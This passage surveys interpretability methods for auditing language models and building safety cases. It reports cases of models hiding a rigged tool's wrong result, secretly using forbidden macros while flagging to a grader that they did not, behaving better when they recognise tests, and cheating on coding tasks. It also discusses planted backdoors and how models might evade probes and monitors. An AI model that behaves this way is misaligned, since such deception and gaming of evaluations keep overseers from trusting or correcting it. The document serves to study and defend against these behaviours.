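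A circuit method did contribute in another case from the same audit. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced its answer more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

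### Interpretability in audits before release

The Sonnet 4.5 system card was Anthropic's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability, and in it Anthropic recommended that examining internals become a standard part of audits before release. Models' awareness of being tested, which had prompted this work, was soon a problem again with Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. According to a passage of the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, this was because the model often said it recognised the scenarios as tests and probably recognised others silently. Anthropic also investigated awareness of tests in Claude Opus 4.5.

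By 2026, Anthropic was auditing models with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words. It used them first on Opus 4.6 and then on Claude Mythos Preview. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and set a variable in its script to indicate that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader, which the model did not mention in its response.

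The next table shows where the leads in four of these cases came from and how the auditors followed them up.

| Finding | Source of the lead | Follow-up | Role of a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bias against AI regulation | Sparse autoencoder features | Questions about policy | None |
| Sonnet 4.5 behaves better when it recognises a test | The model's remarks and growing features | Steering | None so far |
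| Opus 4.6 answers in the wrong language | Odd answers, then text descriptions | A changed prompt and a search of the training data | None |
| Opus 4.6 conceals a tool's wrong result | Automated tests, then text descriptions | An attribution graph | Supported the explanation |

Even the case that used a circuit method did not depend on a hard circuit query. The graph covered a single prompt and did not have to be the smallest possible. It also came after automated tests had found the behaviour and text descriptions had suggested a mechanism. All of these cases except the first come from one company's accounts of its own models, so they don't show how well outside auditors would do.

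The best argument for using circuits in auditing is that they might reveal behaviour that leaves no trace on the prompts an auditor tries. Gurnee and colleagues also used their lens on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began its answer, but the researchers found no such sign on other subjects. An auditor who never asked about code would have missed the cheating. The weights contain the behaviour whatever the prompt, so someone who could read the model's circuits from them might find it without asking about code.

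A search for hidden behaviour could not start from examples, so the auditor would have to either answer a global query, which is harder than a local one, or explain the whole network part by part. Even after explaining every part, the auditor would still have to recognise which ones were dangerous.

### What planted behaviours leave untested

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they trained each behaviour narrowly and explicitly. Such training changes a small part of what a model represents, in ways people can interpret, while a behaviour that emerges by itself may be more diffuse.

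The way researchers plant a behaviour can also make it easier to detect. The model that cheated on coding tasks was first trained on documents describing such cheating, and words like "fake" and "trick" appeared in the lens before it had practised cheating. Practice strengthened the signal, but part of it may reflect the content of the documents rather than the model's tendency to cheat. Having the model continue plain text also worked well on the AuditBench models that had learned from documents, with a success rate of up to 86.6%, but was much less useful on the others.

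AuditBench also does not measure false accusations, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses are not penalised. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours and always submitted the same ten would succeed on 71% of the models without examining any of them. The agents did not have that list, so they had to discover the behaviours they identified. But a developer who audits an ordinary model does not know whether it has a hidden behaviour, and has to investigate every accusation.

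The AuditBench models learned to resist questions and prompts designed to extract a confession, but not to hide anything from a sparse autoencoder or a lens. The results therefore do not show how well these tools would work on a model that had learned to hide from them.

The problems that auditors found in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are better evidence on the first two points, because nobody had planted them. But no complete list of those models' problems exists, so nobody can calculate what share the audits found.

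## Showing that a model will not behave in a certain way

Someone who vouches for a model has to show that it has no hidden behaviour, for example that it will not insert vulnerabilities into code under any prompt. An auditor's failure to find such behaviour does not show this. The claim that oversight depends on finding circuits efficiently is more plausible here than for any other oversight task, because showing that a behaviour is absent requires covering every input or every mechanism, as the hardest circuit queries do.

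### Every input or every mechanism

Let M be the model, X the set of permitted inputs and B the set of outputs that count as misbehaviour. The claim that the model never misbehaves is then

∀x ∈ X: M(x) ∉ B.

The global query for a sufficient circuit asks whether

∃C with |C| ≤ u, such that ∀x: C(x) = M(x).

Both statements cover every x, and nobody can check them for a language model by running it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. An overseer could try to use a circuit in place of the missing runs:

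1. Find a circuit C that is small enough to understand.
2. Show that C never produces an output in B.
3. Show that C agrees with M on every input in X.
4. Conclude that M never produces an output in B.

This argument requires global faithfulness. If C agrees with M only on the tested prompts, the conclusion covers only those prompts, and the overseer could have checked them by reading the model's outputs.

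But the circuit is only a means of proving the absence claim. The claim itself does not assert that a circuit exists, so a SAT solver could in principle settle it with a single query, as long as a computer can quickly recognise the outputs in B. That query may still be too hard for the solver. A circuit supplied by someone else would not remove the problem, because proving that it agrees with M on every input is also hard. The difficulty comes from the number of inputs, so it would remain even if nobody had to search for the circuit.

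A claim that a capability is absent goes further. A model may have learned to do something and never show it, because later training taught it to decline, and a little more training might bring the ability back. The claim therefore has to cover the parts of the network as well as its outputs. One strict way to write it is

there is no C in M such that ∀x: C(x) = T(x),

where T gives the right answer to each problem of the kind in question. This has the form of a global circuit query with T in place of M, and the overseer needs the answer "none exists". A heuristic search that returns nothing does not establish this, since it can miss a circuit that exists. Even an exact search might not be enough, because a circuit that solves only 90% of the problems could still be dangerous.

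Ruling out hidden intentions is even harder, because a proof needs a precise definition of B. A computer can check whether an output contains a certain word, but nobody has a definition of deception that it could check. Any result also applies only to the version of the model that the overseer examined. Barez and colleagues point out that guarantees weaken when a model continues to learn after deployment, since its mechanisms may change without any visible change in its behaviour.

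### A second mechanism that the tests never activate

Suppose a network has 21 inputs, each on or off, and an output of 1 counts as misbehaviour. Neuron p copies the first input. Neuron q outputs max(0, s − 19), where s is the number of the other 20 inputs that are on, so q is active only when all 20 are on. The network outputs 1 if p + q is at least 1.

The circuit {p} disagrees with the network only when the first input is off and the other 20 are all on. This is one combination out of 2,097,152, so 10,000 random tests have a 99.5% chance of showing perfect agreement. If the overseer then ablates p and runs another 10,000 random tests, there is about a 99% chance that the network will output 0 every time. She would then have a minimal circuit that was faithful on every test and an ablation that stopped the behaviour, but neither is evidence about q, because q was probably never active during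 the tests.

Anyone can find q in such a small network by reading its weights. To rule out a neuron like q in a large model, the overseer has to account for every component that could affect the output, including those that were inactive in all her tests. Researchers seldom attempt this with language models. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation can be correct but incomplete. For example, the finding that a certain MLP block retrieves facts about Paris leaves open whether other blocks contribute too. Similarly, they write that a direction that makes a model refuse, or stops it from refusing, may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

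Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can provably plant undetectable backdoors in some models, so no efficient test can certify every model, regardless of supplier, as free of backdoors. The proof does not show that ordinary training produces such backdoors.

### The case for complete understanding

Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is most needed for tasks such as showing that a model will not behave in a certain way. They argue that two models can give the same answers while computing them differently, one by a method that works on new inputs and the other by a shortcut that doesn't. Tests cannot distinguish the two until the shortcut fails. But Barez and colleagues also see "a clear gap between mechanistic explanation and reliable control or safety guarantees". Their argument is therefore about what such guarantees would require. Researchers cannot yet provide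 them, though Barez and colleagues regard the gap as an open challenge rather than a fundamental barrier.

Leo Gao, one of the researchers who trained the weight-sparse models, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead a programmer for a long time, whereas a proper debugger can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know which changes would break it. This matters for claims that a model will not behave in a certain way, because future models will probably differ greatly from those researchers can test today.

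Gao compares the circuit for the task about Mary and John with circuits in sparse models as evidence of progress. The older circuit has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out the MLP blocks. The newer ones explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models that the researchers trained for the purpose. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available tests. He also reports that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. This last limit is the most serious one for showing that a model will not behave in a certain way, because the overseer can't choose which neurons to explain.

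A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal is attainable, because answering even one question about a model perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer. The commenter once hoped for arguments that fall short of proof but are much more reliable than partial methods. Backup components and attention heads that work against the right answer weakened that hope.

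Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find many explanations that each hold for a small region of the data, but none that holds for all of it. Such a collection could be enough to show that a model will not misbehave in a certain way, and it would divide the problem into smaller ones. The overseer would need to show that each explanation rules out the misbehaviour in its own region, and that the regions together cover every permitted input.

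Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has hoped for a reliable check of a model's internals. He argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people cannot stop AI progress but can influence the order in which they build things. On this view, it is important to have the check before the models that most need it. Such a check can be useful without explaining everything, as a medical test can. But doctors learn how often a test misses a disease by following patients until the disease appears. To learn how often a check misses hidden behaviours, researchers rely mainly on behaviours they planted themselves, which may be easier to find than others.

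### The case for partial, tested methods

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) write that it still seems far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing, and models increasingly work through long conversations and use outside tools, which makes their behaviour harder to explain. The error is a particular problem for showing that a mechanism is absent, because the mechanism could be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

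Nanda and colleagues' main argument is about how researchers can tell whether they are making progress. Their team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured success by how few features the autoencoders used and how small the error was. The team learned more by applying them to tasks with measurable results. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on the features would work better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a task that stands in for the real goal, trying the simplest methods first, and developing new ones only if those fail.

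Nanda and colleagues cite Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of partial understanding being enough. They report that the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The model's perfect test score had suggested that it would not misbehave, and a few counterexamples were enough to cast doubt on that. But establishing that a model won't misbehave is much harder, because researchers who find no counterexample with a partial method may have looked in the wrong place.

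Defenders of complete understanding also worry that if developers repeatedly change a model until a partial method, such as a probe, stops raising alarms, they may end up with a model that the probe can no longer read. Commenters on Gao's post expect this to limit how useful partial methods can be, and one adds that in the worst case an AI system might encrypt its thoughts. They think a fuller understanding might be harder to evade, although nobody has shown this.

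Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that complete reverse engineering could work with more time. They call it one bet among several and want to judge it by results on tasks. They also want research to be useful within about ten years, and take seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) will arrive in two to five years. Someone who expects it to arrive much later has more reason to pursue Gao's approach.

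In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the mechanistic programme altogether. They argued that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour cannot be reduced to the workings of small parts. They prefer to study representations spread across the whole network. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to the related complaint that interpretability has produced no major innovations. Its examples include a 2013 image classifier that researchers improved using an interpretability method, and new language-model designs inspired by the attention heads that continue repeated patterns. These examples show that studying parts of a network can be useful, but they do not show that a model lacks a behaviour. Studying representations of the whole network does not show this either, since a rare trigger may leave no trace in them until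 someone uses it.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

An overseer who can't prove that a model will never misbehave can still estimate how often it will. For most language models, asking how often also makes more sense than asking whether misbehavior is possible. These models sample each token at random according to its score, and every token has a nonzero probability, so any output is possible unless the developer cuts off the unlikely tokens.

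Suppose a model never misbehaves in 3,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound on p at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 1 in 1,000.

If the true rate were higher than this bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. By the same rule, 300 clean trials give a bound of 1 in 100, and a bound of 1 in a billion takes 3 billion clean trials. A company that handles 10 million conversations a day could stay within a bound of 1 in 1,000 and still have 10,000 failures every day.

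The bound holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the trials, and only if the trials are independent and the overseer recognises every failure. The next table shows what happens when one of these conditions is not met.

| Situation | Bound on the failure rate in real use |
|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 0.1% |
| The judge misses half of all failures | 0.2% |
| 1% of real use is of a kind absent from the trials | 1.1% |
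| The trials are 100 scenarios, each reworded 30 times, and rewording never changes the result | 3% |

The third row assumes the worst case, in which the model always fails on the untested 1%. This can happen. The model with the 2024 trigger would have produced no failures on 3,000 prompts dated 2023, and the bound would not have applied to prompts dated 2024.

The bound is almost irrelevant against an attacker, who chooses her prompts instead of drawing them from a distribution. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary conversations can occur every time for someone who knows the trigger. The model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, even if the overseer copies the subjects and wording of real conversations perfectly. Running more trials will not correct this difference between testing and real use.

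### Failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied how to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to appear in a random sample. For example, after the overseer ablates p in the network with neurons p and q, the output is 1 only when the other 20 inputs are all on. If each input is independently on half the time, this happens once in 1,048,576 cases on average, and 10,000 random trials have about a 1% chance of including one.

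One approach, importance sampling, deliberately picks inputs that are more likely to cause the failure and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the overseer turns each of the 20 inputs on with a probability of 90% instead of 50%. All 20 are then on in about 12% of trials, so she sees roughly 122 failures in 1,000. Because she has made this input more common, each failure counts for only (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is

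122 × 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷,

which is very close to the true rate, after 1,000 trials instead of millions.

The other approach calculates the rate from the network's internals. The weights show that q needs all 20 inputs, so if the inputs are independent, the probability is (1/2)²⁰. Nobody can do this calculation exactly in a large model, so a method has to approximate how the activations vary and extrapolate to untested cases. ARC researchers compared both approaches on small language models in 2024. Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both did better than ordinary random sampling.

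Neither approach has to find a smallest circuit, but both can miss a mechanism. If the overseer had turned the inputs on with a probability of only 10%, she would almost certainly have seen no failures and estimated the rate as zero. An extrapolation from typical activations can fail in the same way if a neuron like q is inactive in all of them. Its result is an estimate rather than a bound unless someone can also prove a limit on the error. Like the bound from 3,000 trials, the result applies only to the chosen input distribution.

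### Combining several kinds of evidence

An overseer can make up for the weakness of one method by adding others that fail for different reasons. A project at OpenAI in November 2026 gives an example. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the research organisation Apollo Research agreed to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It divided the question into four claims:

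- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it;
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims support one another. A record of internal use that shows no attempts at subversion is evidence only if someone would have noticed an attempt, so the claim about internal use depends on the one about detection. The evidence for the claim about training comes from data and rewards rather than the model's behaviour in tests, so a model that recognises tests cannot easily distort it.

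How much several methods add depends on whether they fail together. Suppose three methods would each miss a hidden tendency 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that 10% of hidden tendencies escape every method because the model recognises when people are examining it, while the misses are independent for the rest. All three methods then miss

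0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 10.7%

of hidden tendencies. A fourth method with the same weakness would lower this only to 10.1%. A method that works when the model recognises a test would help far more.

Evidence from internals can help show that a model will not behave in a certain way, since activations may reveal that the model recognises a test even if its answers don't mention it. A probe or a steering experiment may work as well as a circuit here. But the overseer has to consider whether the model could also have learned to hide from methods that read activations, in which case evidence from internals would have the same weakness as the other methods.

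### What safety cases ask of interpretability

Developers increasingly present such evidence in safety cases, which other industries with dangerous technology have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the system only has to be acceptably safe, a safety case can succeed without proving that misbehaviour is impossible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk.

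Companies' safety frameworks set similar standards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that the risks from highly capable models be "sufficiently minimized" before deployment and, for the most capable ones, during development too. The version of Anthropic's policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) required a case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". Neither standard requires proof that a behavior is absent, and a developer could try to meet either one with tests, monitoring and limits on the model's access.

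In September 2026, after several incidents with its agents, OpenAI proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures that include checking training data, isolating models from outside systems, and monitoring agents live so that a run can pause automatically. Under the proposal, developers would also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress.

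None of these measures requires interpreting the model's internals. The outline in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* doesn't require it either, although it includes investigating the root causes of misaligned behaviour, which interpretability could help with. Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

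OpenAI's later account of its practice, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), emphasizes containment more than any claim about the model itself. The company writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and depends heavily on sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Its monitors judge a model by its written reasoning and actions. This replaces the claim that the model will never attempt harm with the claim that an attempt would fail or that someone would notice it in time. Engineers can inspect and test a sandbox more easily than a neural network, but a sandbox can also have unknown weaknesses. OpenAI concludes from the attack on Hugging Face that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

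The outside assessments that OpenAI arranged in November 2026 to complement its safety cases include interpretability work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, researchers from the company Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers with debugging and alignment, and will publish their findings. Their work could also improve the evidence on whether models recognise when they are being tested.
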